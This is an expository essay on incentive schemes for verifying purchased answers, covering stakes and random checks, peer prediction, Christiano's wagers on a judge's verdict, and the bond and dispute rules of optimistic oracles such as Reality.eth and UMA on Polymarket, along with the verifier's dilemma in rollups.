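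Cancelling a question can bring back the refund problem. If X cancels it before Q sees the answer, X can safely return everyone's money apart from the fee. Once Q has seen the answer, a full refund would let her get answers for free by writing questions with hidden flaws. If she proves the flaw, she should get her deposit back but still pay the $100. A should get her stake back, and the $50 that would have been her reward should go to the charity.

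Careful wording will probably not prevent most disputes. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket questions, half of which had led to disputes, and asked them to identify the disputed ones. The best model was right 57 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers infer that disputes come mainly from later events, such as conflicting reports and slow official confirmation. The models may have been bad at spotting ambiguity, but a word like "restaurant" also looks clear until a borderline case comes up.

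## Random checks and bets on the verdict

Judging an answer properly takes time. Q may need three months to test a molecule, and X then has to read the records. Q and X can save most of that time by checking only some answers, provided that A can't tell in advance whether hers will be checked.

Suppose Q is a drug company that buys 200 answers a year but can test only ten. After each answer arrives, X decides at random whether to have it checked, with a 5 per cent chance that it is. If X selects the answer, Q tests the molecule and reports on it as usual. Otherwise, Q gets its deposit back at once and uses the answer untested. This method suits only questions where an answer that is probably right is good enough.

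### Paying only for checked answers

One option is for A to gain or lose money only if X checks her answer, and otherwise just to get her stake back. Let m be the probability of a check. Her average gain from answering is

m × (p × w − (1 − p) × s).

The answerer's confidence threshold is still s/(w + s), because m multiplies both the gain and the loss. But if the reward and the stake are $50 each and m is 5 per cent, an answerer who is certain she is right gains only $2.50 on average, which may not be enough to make writing the answer worthwhile. Lying instead of telling the truth would lower her average payoff by only $5.

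Dividing the reward and the stake by m solves this, making each $1,000. However confident A is, her average gain is then the same as if X checked every answer on the $50 terms. Lying again costs her $100 on average, and she has as much reason as before to do research. If all 200 answers are right, Q still spends about $10,000 a year on rewards, now in roughly ten payments of $1,000. However, A has to find $1,000 for the stake, and even if she is certain of her answer, she earns nothing 19 times out of 20.

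Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, applied the same arithmetic to bets too small to pay for a judge. In his example, John and Mary have each bet $5 on whether it will rain. The meteorologist who would judge the bet charges $5, but the rules allow only 10 per cent of the pot, or $1, to go on judging. The bank holding the money therefore runs an "audit lottery", gambling the $10 at fair odds for a one-in-five chance of $50. If the bank wins, 10 per cent of the $50 pays the meteorologist, and whoever is right about the rain collects the other $45. If the bank loses, the bets are worthless and nobody has to judge them. Whoever is right therefore collects $9 on average. Hanson suggests that people who dislike the extra risk could insure themselves by betting on the other side of the lottery.

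### Paying for unchecked answers

Many sellers would rather have $50 for certain than a small chance of $1,000. Q could pay the ordinary reward for every answer that X doesn't check, as well as for every answer that passes a check. A then loses her stake only if X checks her answer and finds it wrong. Her average gain is

w − m × (1 − p) × (w + s).

With a $50 stake and a 5 per cent checking rate, this rule is an invitation to cheat, since someone who is certain to be wrong gains $45 on average. To deter her, Q needs m × (w + s) to be at least w, which means a stake of $950. Even that doesn't deter guessing. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of being right would still gain $5 on average. To keep out everyone whose confidence is below a threshold t, Q needs a stake of

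s = w / (m × (1 − t)) − w.

For a 50 per cent threshold, this comes to $1,950. The table shows the stakes for other checking rates, with the reward fixed at $50.

| Checking rate | Deters someone sure to be wrong | 50% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $50 | $450 |
| 50% | $50 | $150 | $950 |
| 20% | $200 | $450 | $2,450 |
| 5% | $950 | $1,950 | $9,950 |
| 1% | $4,950 | $9,950 | $49,950 |

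With a stake of $1,950, A's average gain is again what it would be if X checked every answer on the $50 terms. The stake is nearly twice what she would need if Q paid only for checked answers, but when A is certain of her answer, she can count on her $50 as long as X makes no mistakes. If X fails one right answer in ten, she has a 1-in-200 chance of losing $1,950 despite answering correctly.

Rare checks also give A more reason to bribe X and Q. If X draws a wrong answer to check, a favourable verdict is now worth $2,000 to A instead of $100, so she can offer X a larger bribe. She would also pay Q up to $1,950 to stay silent. To make that deal unprofitable, Q's deposit would have to exceed $1,950, even though the reward for the answer is only $50.

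### Comparing answers with one another

Q might hope to use fewer checks or smaller stakes by buying the same answer from several people and paying them when they agree. Methods that score people's reports against one another are called peer prediction. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach's jurors worked under a simple version, earning more if they voted with the majority.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown asked in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) whether peer prediction reduces the need for checks. Their main example is a large class in which students grade one another's essays and teaching assistants have time to mark only a few. A student can read an essay carefully or glance at its length, formatting and grammar, which takes almost no effort.

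A student who wants to agree with the other graders should read as carefully as they do, even if they only glance at the essays. Some designs try to discourage glancing by paying only for agreement beyond chance, so students who give every essay a B earn nothing. But students who grade on formatting can still earn money, because formatting varies from essay to essay. They agree about each essay and give different essays different grades, just as careful readers do.

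Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme based on the students' reports alone can prevent students, in every class, from doing better by all glancing at the work than by all reading it carefully, unless the designer knows in advance how careful grades are distributed. Their proof considers a class in which grades based on a glance follow the same statistical pattern as careful ones. The scheme then pays the same for both, and since reading takes effort, every student is better off if the whole class glances.

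The assistants' marks make it possible to tell the two apart. For essays that the assistants don't mark, Gao and colleagues therefore compared rewarding students through peer prediction with giving them a fixed reward whatever the grade. The fixed reward works like Q's reward for unchecked answers.

Suppose a student is grading essays, and reading one carefully takes effort worth 2 points to her. If an assistant also marks the essay, she earns 10 points on average for a careful grade and 2 for a glance. Otherwise, she gets a fixed number of points however she grades. Careful reading therefore earns her an average of 8 points times the chance that an assistant marks the essay, so it is worthwhile if assistants mark more than a quarter of the essays. The number of fixed points doesn't affect this, and she doesn't have to guess what her classmates will do.

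Suppose the other essays earn points for agreement instead. Each student gets 6 points if everyone glances, because glances agree perfectly, and 5 if everyone reads, because careful readers sometimes differ. A student who reads while everyone else glances gets 3, so she will read only if the assistants mark more than about 45 per cent of the essays. If the teacher only wants the class to be better off when everyone reads than when everyone glances, the assistants still have to mark a third. They must mark more essays than they would without the points for agreement, because the checks now have to outweigh the reward for glancing with everyone else.

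Those numbers are only an illustration, but Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer prediction never reduces the number of checks required for any scheme they knew of that works without advance knowledge of the grades. For some of these schemes, the proof requires extra conditions on how they score predictions. A later summary, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020), reports that the fixed-payment method worked well over three years in a large class. It describes the experimental record of peer prediction as mixed, with several studies finding honest reports and another finding people colluding on uninformative ones.

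Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, object that Gao and colleagues held the payments fixed. Increasing the payments can make the necessary checking rate as low as desired, just as Q can with a $1,950 stake, so the number of checks is a poor measure of how well a scheme works. They prefer to measure how much money a scheme needs to produce a given level of effort. They also note that harsh penalties can motivate people with very few checks, but that most real applications can't make workers pay. A stake removes that restriction for people who can afford one.

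Xu and colleagues simulated 50 workers and 500 tasks, with five workers on each task and higher pay for workers who ranked higher. At a medium level of effort, two simple schemes that paid for agreement motivated workers better than checking 60 per cent of the tasks would have. However, the simulated workers who made no effort answered at random, so they could agree only by chance. Gao and colleagues had assumed the opposite, that people who make no effort agree perfectly. Which result applies depends on whether people can easily agree without making an effort, and Xu and colleagues accept that they often can.

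Chemists could probably agree on an answer without knowing the right one. If Q asked five of them for a molecule and paid them for agreeing, those who didn't know the answer could all name the best-known catalyst for similar reactions. Scientist A, with her unpublished discovery, would be the only one to name the right molecule and would earn nothing. Peer prediction would therefore work worst for answers that only one expert knows, which are the ones Q most wants to buy.

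### Christiano's wagers

Random checks use up some of X's time on answers that nobody doubts. X could instead let people who know the subject bet on what X would decide, and hear the case only if their bets show that they disagree. Paul Christiano describes such a scheme in *Of arguments and wagers* (2020). He wrote it in 2014 while thinking about how to supervise very intelligent machines, but he explains the scheme using an example with three people.

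Alice thinks that a higher minimum wage would reduce poverty at a reasonable cost, Bob thinks it wouldn't, and each hopes to convince Judy. Judy could decide whom she believes if she listened for long enough, but she is short of time, so she offers them a bet in which the winner of the argument gains $100 and the loser pays $100. If either refuses, she declares the case settled without hearing it. If both accept, she listens and decides. Alice and Bob are betting on what Judy will believe after hearing them, not directly on the minimum wage.

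Judy learns more by offering different odds. If Alice will risk $200 to win $100, she must think she has at least a two-in-three chance of convincing Judy, by the same calculation that gives A's confidence threshold. If Bob will take the other side of that bet but would refuse worse odds, Judy can put the probability that she would side with Alice at two-thirds without hearing the case.

Sometimes Alice and Bob will each risk $200 to win $100, so each claims a two-in-three chance of winning. Judy can then accept both bets. Because they bet on opposite verdicts, she collects $200 from the loser and pays $100 to the winner. She makes $100 for listening whichever side she agrees with, so she has no financial reason to favour either. That is also why none of the money has to go to a charity, unlike in Knuteson's protocol.

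Christiano expects both sides to overstate their chances when the stakes are small. Alice might risk ten cents to win one cent because she wants Judy to agree with her. Judy therefore keeps raising the stakes until Alice and Bob offer nearly the same odds or the gap between them is large enough to pay for her time.

Suppose Judy values the time it would take to hear the case at $150. Alice can buy a ticket that pays a fixed sum if Judy sides with her, and Bob can buy one that pays the same sum if Judy sides with him. The price each will pay implies a probability that Alice would win. Judy's profit is the gap between the two probabilities, multiplied by the winning ticket's payout.

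| Winning ticket pays | Alice's chance, by her bid | Alice's chance, by Bob's bid | Judy's profit from a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 80% | 40% | $40 |
| $300 | 75% | 50% | $75 |
| $1,000 | 70% | 60% | $100 |
| $3,000 | 67% | 65% | $60 |

Here the profit never reaches $150, so Judy doesn't hold a hearing. By the last row the two sides have nearly converged, and she concludes that Alice would have had about a 66 per cent chance of convincing her.

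If Alice and Bob were more stubborn, they might still put Alice's chance of winning at 75 and 45 per cent respectively when the winning ticket was worth $500. Alice would then pay $375 for her ticket and Bob $275 for his. Judy would collect $650, hear the arguments, pay $500 to the winner and keep $150. If Alice's true chance was 60 per cent, she and Bob would each lose $75 on average.

Judy's profit comes from Alice and Bob, so they have a reason to settle the disagreement themselves. Christiano suggests they could do more research, consult an expert, or pay Judy for her opinion on one key issue, and then adjust their odds.

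Raising the ticket's payout also makes it more expensive for Alice to exaggerate. If Judy's agreement is worth $100 to Alice, she might pay up to $100 too much for her ticket. That could raise her bid by 10 percentage points when the ticket pays $1,000, but by only one point when it pays $10,000.

### Smaller claims and bets without money

So far, Judy has to be able to follow the whole argument if she holds a hearing. Christiano then lets Alice and Bob bet on parts of it. For example, Alice might summarize a study, and Bob might reply that the study is too flawed to use. They bet on which statement Judy would find more helpful, and she hears the dispute only if the gap between their odds is large enough to pay for her time. If the dispute involves further claims that she can't assess, they bet on those in the same way.

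Judy has to read each claim as she would have read it at the start. Christiano's example is the claim that an algorithm is "efficient". If Judy would have taken this to mean fast in practice, Bob can't win by explaining later that computer scientists use the word in a technical sense.

Christiano applies the method to a dispute over how many trees there are in North America. Suppose both experts know the number but Bob lies about it. Alice asks for separate figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico, and at least one of Bob's must be wrong. She then asks for figures east and west of the Mississippi, and so on, until they disagree about the trees on one hill, which somebody can count. If each step halves the disputed area, about 25 steps narrow it from the whole continent to a square kilometre. Bob should expect to lose his bet at any step where Judy investigates, so he has little reason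 to start lying. Honest experts with different evidence are harder to handle, because they may disagree about the probabilities at every step.

Money is awkward when an argument contains many such bets, so Christiano replaces it with attention points, each worth perhaps one minute of Judy's time. She gives out one point for each minute she is willing to spend on the whole issue. She hears a dispute if her profit in points would exceed the number of minutes it would take. Anyone who runs out of points can't make any more claims.

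To limit the effect of luck, Christiano recommends staking at most 1/√N of all the points on each of N similar claims. With 600 points and 100 claims, the limit is 60 points a claim. Over 100 even bets of that size, ordinary luck could move about 600 points either way, which is the whole supply. Yet the bets total 6,000 points, ten times the number of minutes Judy has set aside. Christiano argues that this ratio can grow exponentially when claims depend on further claims.

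He leaves some details open, including how Judy would know in advance how long a hearing will take. She could guess, or Alice and Bob could bet on that as well.

### Readers' objections

The essay drew several objections on the forum LessWrong. A reader who posts as lionhearted wrote that he would not risk $80 to win $1 even if he was 99 per cent sure of a claim. If a thoughtful person was willing to take the other side, he would suspect that he had made a mistake, and would put the chance of that above one in fifty. The bet would then lose money on average, because it needs 98.8 per cent confidence to break even.

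Christiano didn't reply to this comment. The effect partly helps Judy, because an expert who becomes less sure on seeing an opponent's offer is taking the opponent's evidence into account, which should bring their odds closer together. But experts who fear the other side knows more may refuse to bet at all, and Judy would then mistake caution for a weak case. Lionhearted thought people would accept fairly close odds if preparing an argument was quick, they had plenty of money and there were enough other bets to even out their luck. He also suggested opening each claim to anyone who disagreed with the stated confidence, so that it didn't depend on two people.

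Markets with few traders are a problem for Hanson's science bets too. In a thin market, a small purchase can move the price a lot, and traders prefer markets where that doesn't happen, so a market can stay thin because people expect it to. Hanson proposed automated traders that would always offer a price. He also pointed out that people constantly make ordinary bets, which have only two traders.

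Another reader, cousin_it, objected that the odds would depend on who was richer. Suppose Alice thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of convincing Judy but has only $100, while Bob is rich and puts her chance at 20 per cent. Alice can afford a ticket that pays at most about $111, which would give Judy a profit of about $78. If Judy's time is worth $150, she won't hold a hearing for that, and at higher stakes only Bob can bid.

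Christiano replied that the scheme works if people on each side are willing to risk the value of Judy's time. If they aren't, Judy has to risk some of her own attention by giving people a budget of minutes to bet with. This would put Alice and Bob on an equal footing, but Judy would have to decide who deserves a budget, and strangers could claim one even if they knew nothing.

Cousin_it also worried that Alice and Bob might cooperate to mislead Judy, especially on questions with more than two possible answers. If both wanted her to believe the same falsehood, they could quote the same high odds, and she would never hold a hearing. Christiano conceded the point. His scheme needs at least one expert to argue for the truth, and he was counting on "some density of experts" who would argue for it because it was true. That is a demanding assumption for a question such as Q's, where two rival chemists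 could easily back two different molecules that both fail. A third chemist would have to see the molecules before betting against them, and A would rather keep them secret.

Even honest experts are betting on Judy's verdict rather than on the truth. If she would accept a false but persuasive claim 70 per cent of the time, someone who knows it is false should still offer odds that imply a 70 per cent chance of her accepting it. If Judy relies on those odds, she will think the claim is probably true without having heard the argument. Breaking the argument into smaller claims helps only if she judges those claims more accurately than the whole argument.

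### A small trial

*Part 2 amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, also published on *LessWrong*, describes a trial that combined forecasts of a judge's verdict with random checks. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking claims in books. She picked ten claims from a history of European industrialisation, and 19 forecasters predicted what she would conclude about each after roughly 45 minutes of research. She then drew eight at random and spent six hours investigating them. The forecasters didn't know which she would draw, so they had a reason to work on all ten.

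The average of their forecasts scored about as well as giving a 70 per cent chance to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's guesses, which she made beforehand in three minutes per claim, scored more like giving such an event a 5 per cent chance. A separate group of paid online workers did about as badly as she did, though they had less time and didn't know who the judge would be.

The forecasters may have influenced the verdicts they were predicting. Before she decided, Van Nostrand read their sources and arguments with the explicit predictions and opinions taken out. She looked at the forecasts only afterwards and changed none of her conclusions.

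The forecasts were also expensive. The organisers estimated that a forecast from the whole group cost 20 per cent more than asking Van Nostrand directly, not counting the organisers' own time. Drawing fewer claims would have saved her hours but not the forecasters'. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim, so a smaller group might have done nearly as well for less money. However, the first person to answer was often one of the best forecasters.

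Eight claims out of ten were checked in the trial, so it provides little evidence of how people behave when checks are rare. The organisers expected to have to raise the rewards in proportion if they asked about more claims than Van Nostrand could judge.

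## Open challenges backed by rising bonds

Christiano's wagers can start only after Judy finds two people who disagree. A protocol can spare her the search by publishing every answer and accepting it unless somebody bets against it within a set time. If nobody bets, Q doesn't have to report and X doesn't have to rule.

Programmers developed these protocols for blockchains, which are public records that many computers keep jointly. A blockchain can hold an insurance contract written as software, but the software has no direct access to facts such as whether a flight was late. An oracle is a system that supplies such facts. In an optimistic oracle, anyone may put up a stake, called a bond, for or against an answer. The oracle accepts an answer backed by a bond unless someone challenges it in time.

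Scientist A would get little from this arrangement. Everyone can read the answers, so Q's competitors would see A's molecule as soon as Q did, and few strangers could test it before the time to challenge ran out. Open challenges work best for public facts that an outsider can look up in a few minutes.

### Reality.eth's rules

Reality.eth is an oracle of this kind on the Ethereum blockchain. Reality.eth's *White paper* gives the procedure:

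1. Q posts a question and, if she likes, a bounty. She names an adjudicator, X, and sets a timer, for example 24 hours. She can also set an earliest time for answers.
2. Anyone may answer by posting a bond. That answer becomes the official one and the timer starts.
3. Until the timer runs out, anyone may post a different answer, or the same one again, with at least twice the previous bond. The new answer becomes official and the timer restarts.
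4. Before the timer runs out, anyone may also pay X to decide. The question then freezes until X names the final answer.
5. If the timer runs out first, the official answer becomes final.
6. The last person to have given the final answer collects the bounty. Everyone who gave that answer gets their bonds back. Each bond behind a wrong answer goes to the next person who gave the right one.

The white paper works through an example with a bounty of 100, in which the right answer is "yes".

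| Person | Answer | Bond | Who gets the bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | 1 | Alice |
| Bob | No | 2 | Alice |
| Alice | Yes | 4 | Alice |
| Bob | No | 8 | Charlie |
| Charlie | Yes | 16 | Charlie |
| Dave | No | 32 | Charlie |
| Charlie | Yes | 64 | Charlie |

Charlie also owes Alice 4, because he took over an answer that she had already given. The four net results add up to the bounty:

| Person | Bonds lost | Bonds won | Takeover payment | Bounty | Net result |
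|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | +2 | +4 | 0 | +6 |
| Bob | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Charlie | 0 | +40 | −4 | +100 | +136 |
| Dave | −32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −32 |
| **Total** | **−42** | **+42** | **0** | **+100** | **+100** |

The total is now slightly lower because, according to Reality.eth's *Fees and payments*, versions since 2.1 burn 2.5 per cent of every claimed bond except the final one. The six earlier bonds in the example add up to 63, so the burn would be about 1.6.

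In Knuteson's protocol, forfeited money goes to a charity so that Q can't profit from a false report. With rising bonds, Bob's money can safely go to Alice because she doesn't decide whether he was wrong. She gets it only if nobody is willing to bet against her or X rules in her favor.

### Copying a correct answer

Reality.eth lets people repeat an answer because the person who knows it may not have enough money to defend it. Alice might have had no money left after posting her bond of 4, but Charlie defended her answer with larger bonds. Without the takeover payment, though, a rich person could wait for a reliable answerer and repeat her answer with a bigger bond, and she would earn nothing for it.

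The payment equals the last bond that the earlier answerer posted, so it protects answerers in proportion to what they risk. If nobody disputes Alice's first answer, which carries a bond of 1, a copier can post a bond of 2, pay Alice 1 and collect the bounty of 100, for a gain of 99. If Alice had opened with a bond of 100, copying her would gain nothing. The system therefore still favours people with money. In the white paper's example, Alice was right from the start and earned 6, while Charlie earned 136.

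Someone might also copy Alice's answer before the blockchain has recorded it, because other users can see it while it waits. To prevent this, Alice can first send her bond with a hash, a code computed from her answer and a number only she knows. Nobody can work out the answer from the hash, but it holds her place in the record. She then has one-eighth of the timer, or three hours of a 24-hour timer, to reveal the answer and the number. If she doesn't, she loses her bond as though she had been wrong.

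Other people can answer while her answer is sealed, but the record lists them after her, so anyone who gives the same answer owes her the takeover payment. After she reveals her answer, that payment is her only protection against people who copy it.

### Paying for a ruling

The person who pays X's fee doesn't get it back, even if X agrees with her. But if X rejects the official answer, she wins the bond behind it, and X should also direct the bounty to her. George explains in *The Kleros-Realitio Oracle Explainer* (Realitio is the former name of Reality.eth) that the two sides can keep doubling their bonds until the bond to be won is larger than the fee.

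Suppose the fee is $300 and the first bond is $1. The tenth answer carries a bond of $512, the first one larger than the fee. A challenger should then pay for a ruling if she thinks her chance of winning is at least 59 per cent, leaving aside the bounty and any earlier bonds of her own. With a 24-hour timer, the two sides could take nine days to reach that point. If the first bond were $256, a single challenge would raise it to $512.

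George describes using Kleros, a court that draws jurors from its token holders, as the adjudicator. Kleros pays jurors for voting with the majority, much as Caragiannis and Schwartzbach proposed, and at the time it drew 500 jurors for each Reality.eth case. Using that many jurors for every late flight would be far too expensive, but it is affordable if few people ask for a ruling and the losing side's bond covers the bill.

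The threat of a ruling works only if people trust X. Reality.eth warns that an untrustworthy arbitrator makes the answers unreliable, and the white paper concedes that the system leaves finding the truth to the arbitrator Q chose.

A challenger also has to name a better answer, which is harder than spotting a bad one. According to the white paper, this will probably cause trouble for questions with many plausible answers, because someone who sees that the official answer is wrong may fear that her own answer will lose too. For example, a chemist might know that a particular molecule can't work but not know which one does.

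### How UMA's optimistic oracle runs

UMA avoids this difficulty because its challengers only have to say that an answer is wrong. It also allows just one challenge to each answer, so the bonds don't keep rising. As UMA describes the process, somebody requests a fact and sets a reward, a bond and a waiting period. A proposer posts the bond with an answer. If nobody disputes the answer within that period, the proposer gets the bond back and collects the reward. A disputer must post an equal bond.

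Holders of UMA's token then vote on the dispute. They have 24 hours to submit sealed votes and another 24 to reveal them, so they can't copy each other. An outcome needs at least 65 per cent of staked tokens to win. Voters who miss the vote or back another outcome lose about 0.1 per cent of their stake to those who backed the winner, according to UMA's *FAQs*.

The winner of a dispute receives only part of the loser's bond. UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters* gives an example from version 3 of the oracle, in which each side posts $10,000. The winner gets $15,000 and UMA keeps $5,000. If the winner took everything, a liar who saw a challenge coming could quickly dispute his own answer and recover both bonds. With the split, he would lose $5,000 by doing this.

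Under version 2, the winner gets half of the part of the bond above a fixed fee. Polymarket uses a modified form of it. Its usual bond is $750, of which the winner of a dispute receives $250, according to Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?*. A disputer therefore risks $750 to gain $250 and needs to be at least 75 per cent sure of winning to break even. The proposer usually earns just $5. If disputers caught every error, proposing would pay only for people who are more than 99.3 per cent sure of their answer.

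Polymarket allows two hours for a challenge. The first dispute opens a new round with a new proposal, and a second dispute sends the question to a vote, in which case settlement takes four to six days in all. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that audited UMA's latest contracts for Polymarket in July 2026, explains that UMA's voters still decide the first dispute, but the market settles according to the newest round. One careless proposal therefore needn't delay settlement for days. But a person who wants a delay can cause one by disputing two correct proposals, at a cost of $1,500.

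UMA's staff and Polymarket control parts of this process, so it is not fully open. According to OpenZeppelin, managers can change the bond, the waiting period and the permitted proposers for a single question, and the software doesn't limit how long a question can stay unresolved.

### Who may propose

Until 2025, anyone with a bond could propose an answer (ChainSecurity, *Code Assessment of the UMA Sports Oracle Smart Contracts*, 2025). In July 2025, *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a contract that would let Polymarket restrict proposals to a list of approved people. UMA passed the plan on 6 August (The Block, *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*).

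A proposer needs at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95 per cent to get on the whitelist. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* says that the company Risk Labs updates it monthly, and that newcomers can build a record on questions the whitelist doesn't cover. Polymarket's documentation still says that anyone can propose, but Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist* says that most Polymarket questions accept only approved proposers, though anyone may still dispute a proposal.

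UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that wrong proposals fell by 59 per cent and disputes by 68 per cent in the first month, compared with August. The list of managed proposers grew from 37 addresses to 177 by November. The drops are large, but comparing two months can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the mix of questions.

It is also a little surprising. Someone who is right 95 per cent of the time would lose about $33 per proposal if disputers caught every error, so the bond should already have driven out people the list excludes, but evidently it didn't. Polymarket Guide blames first-time proposers for many disputes, and a newcomer who has misread the rules may feel certain of a wrong answer. A bond deters people who know they might be wrong. Past accuracy can also be used to identify people who don't realise they might be wrong, but using it means giving up the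 anonymity that Knuteson wanted.

### Why checkers stop checking

UMA reports that 99.8 per cent of requests currently settle without a vote. An answer also stands if nobody looks at it, so this figure doesn't measure how many answers are right.

Suppose checking an answer costs c and catching a false one earns b. If a share x of answers is false, a check gains x × b − c on average, so it is worthwhile only when

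x > c/b.

If a check costs $5 and a catch earns $500, checking loses money when fewer than 1 per cent of answers are false, so checkers stop. Every lie then succeeds, so liars return and checking becomes profitable again. A forum thread, *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard*, compares checkers to police officers and says there will be no police if they are paid per crime solved.

This problem, the verifier's dilemma, also affects rollups, which process transactions outside a main blockchain and post claims about the results for others to challenge. Both *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023) and *opML* (2024), a design for running machine-learning models in a similar way, find no equilibrium in which checkers always check or never check. Each side has to act unpredictably, so some answers are false and checkers examine only some of the answers.

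The checking rate follows from the liar's payoff. Let w be the reward for an accepted answer, g the outside gain from a false one, s the bond, and y the chance that somebody checks. Honesty earns w. A lie earns w + g if nobody checks and loses s if somebody does. The two are equally profitable when

y = g / (w + g + s).

With a reward of $50, an outside gain of $450 and a bond of $1,000, half of which goes to the checker, y is 30 per cent. Out of 1,000 answers, ten are false. Checkers catch three of them, and the other seven stand.

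Changing the payments has some odd effects.

| Payments | False answers | Checking rate | False answers that stand, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1% | 30% | 7.0 |
| Bond of $2,000, checker still gets $500 | 1% | 18% | 8.2 |
| Bond of $2,000, checker gets half | 0.5% | 18% | 4.1 |
| A check costs $1 | 0.2% | 30% | 1.4 |
| Checker also loses $4,500 if a lie stands | 0.1% | 30% | 0.7 |

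Doubling the bond without paying checkers more doesn't change the share of answers that are lies, because that share depends only on what checkers pay and earn. Liars have more to lose, so fewer checks are needed to keep lying at that level, and slightly more lies go uncaught. The larger bond helps if checkers receive part of the increase. Giving them all of it would help even more, but then liars could dispute their own answers for free.

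Cheaper checks help directly. *Incentive Schemes for (Optimistic) Rollup Validators*, a summary of the 2023 paper, recommends them along with larger deposits on both sides and more total value in the system. More value can help if the checkers own some of it. In *opML*, the equilibrium share of lies is the cost of a check divided by the sum of the checker's reward and the checker's loss from an undetected lie. On Polymarket, a trader who would lose $10,000 from a wrong verdict would spend $5 on a check if even one answer in 2,000 was false. Traders with money in the market are probably better checkers than people trying to win bonds, except in small markets where nobody has much to lose.

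Competition between checkers makes matters slightly worse, because only the first to dispute is paid. If many people each check occasionally and independently, some will duplicate each other's work. At a 30 per cent checking rate, the share of lies would have to rise from 1 to about 1.2 per cent for checkers to cover their costs.

Checkers could save the $5 cost of checking by challenging at random. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, finds that if the penalty for a wrong challenge is very small, they would rather do this than pay to check. If 1 per cent of answers are false, a random challenge wins $500 one time in a hundred and loses the challenger's bond the other 99 times, so a bond of just over $5 is enough to make checking the better choice. 0xkowloon, in *Market Resolution*, similarly explains that UMA requires both sides to pay because otherwise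 one side could cause trouble for free.

Even when nobody lies, checkers can find mistakes. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that UMA's proposers were right 98.2 per cent of the time. At that rate, a check on a $750 bond would earn the first disputer an average of $4.50, so checking would pay if it took only a few minutes. When approved proposers make 59 per cent fewer errors, a check earns 59 per cent less, and the remaining errors may be harder to catch.

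X could give checkers a reason to keep checking by planting false answers and withdrawing any that nobody challenged. If 1 per cent of answers were plants, checkers would break even without any real lies to catch. X would have to pay out $500 for each plant they caught, or $5 per answer if they caught them all. Checking an answer also costs $5, so planting false answers doesn't remove the cost of checking.

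Checkers also need to be able to object in time. ChainSecurity found that UMA's contracts accepted questions with more than 8,066 bytes of text but failed when anyone tried to dispute the answers, so a false answer would have stood even if people noticed it. UMA has since fixed the flaw. A congested network can also keep objections from arriving in time, so Reality.eth advises people to allow for delays when they set the timer.

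### Questions that nobody wants answered

On Reality.eth, a person can post a question with a large bounty and answer it himself, perhaps in the same transaction. He gets the bounty back and pays only network fees. He may just want to draw attention to some information, but he could also hide a false answer among hundreds of correctly answered questions.

If checkers stop when fewer than 1 per cent of answers are false, and they can't tell his questions apart, he needs 100 decoys to hide one lie. Reality.eth therefore lets X charge a fee for every question. A fee of ten cents would add $10 to the cost of the decoys, while a fee of $5 would add $500. Honest questioners would have to pay the same fee, and $5 is a lot for a question about a late flight.

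The fee also gives X an income when disputes are rare. A spammer could appoint himself as arbitrator and charge nothing, so users can ignore questions whose arbitrator is unknown to them or charges too little.

### Challengers without enough money

An honest challenger may know the answer but lack the money to back it. If a liar has posted $256 on Reality.eth, the challenger needs $512 to reply. Paying X's $300 fee is cheaper, but many people can't afford that either. Even if she wins, she receives only the liar's $256 bond, so she loses $44 unless the bounty or her own earlier bonds make up the difference. Seer's *Raise a dispute*, a guide to a prediction market that uses Kleros, recommends the fixed fee to users who find the next bond too high. A ruling there typically takes up to 14 days and 12 hours, or longer after an appeal.

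The fee limits how far a rich liar can outbid everyone else, but X can't set it very low without skimping on evidence. UMA's challengers match the bond only once, but UMA warns that a very high bond can still deter people from disputing bad proposals, and that frequent proposers need enough capital to have several bonds locked up at once.

Rollups face the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Arbitrum, a rollup on Ethereum, requires a bond of 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency. It lets strangers pool money to challenge a false claim, and they have about 6.4 days to raise the bond. Contributors risk their money on a verdict they may not be able to check themselves, so somebody has to persuade them first. Arbitrum also pays honest proposers for the interest they lose while their bonds are locked up, which at 3 per cent a year would be about two ether for a week.

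Cartesi's *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* argues that an attacker who wins may take all the money in the rollup, whereas an honest challenger who wins gets none of it. The attacker can therefore afford to spend far more.

Small bonds don't solve this, because an attacker can make many false claims under different names and force the honest side to answer them all. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm* estimates how much the honest side would have to spend if an attacker burned a million ether. It would be a million ether under a system from Optimism, another rollup, where the bond is only 0.08 ether, and 150,000 under Arbitrum's, where the bond is 3,600 ether. These figures come from Cartesi, which is promoting Dave as a better design, but they illustrate a real conflict, since a bond small enough for anyone to challenge also makes the system cheap to attack.

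### Which disputes reach the adjudicator

If everybody expects X to rule "yes", nobody will pay to argue for "no", so the disputes that reach X should be harder than the average question. Lawyers see the same selection effect in lawsuits, which people settle when both sides can predict the verdict.

*The Judging Game* (Katz and Sandroni, 2022) models a plaintiff who claims money from a defendant. Suppose the claim is for $1,000 and a trial would cost each side $200. If the plaintiff thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of winning, she expects to gain $400 from a trial. If the defendant thinks her chance is 50 per cent, he expects to lose $700. Both would therefore prefer any settlement between $400 and $700 to a trial. They go to court only if her estimate of her chance exceeds his by more than 40 percentage points.

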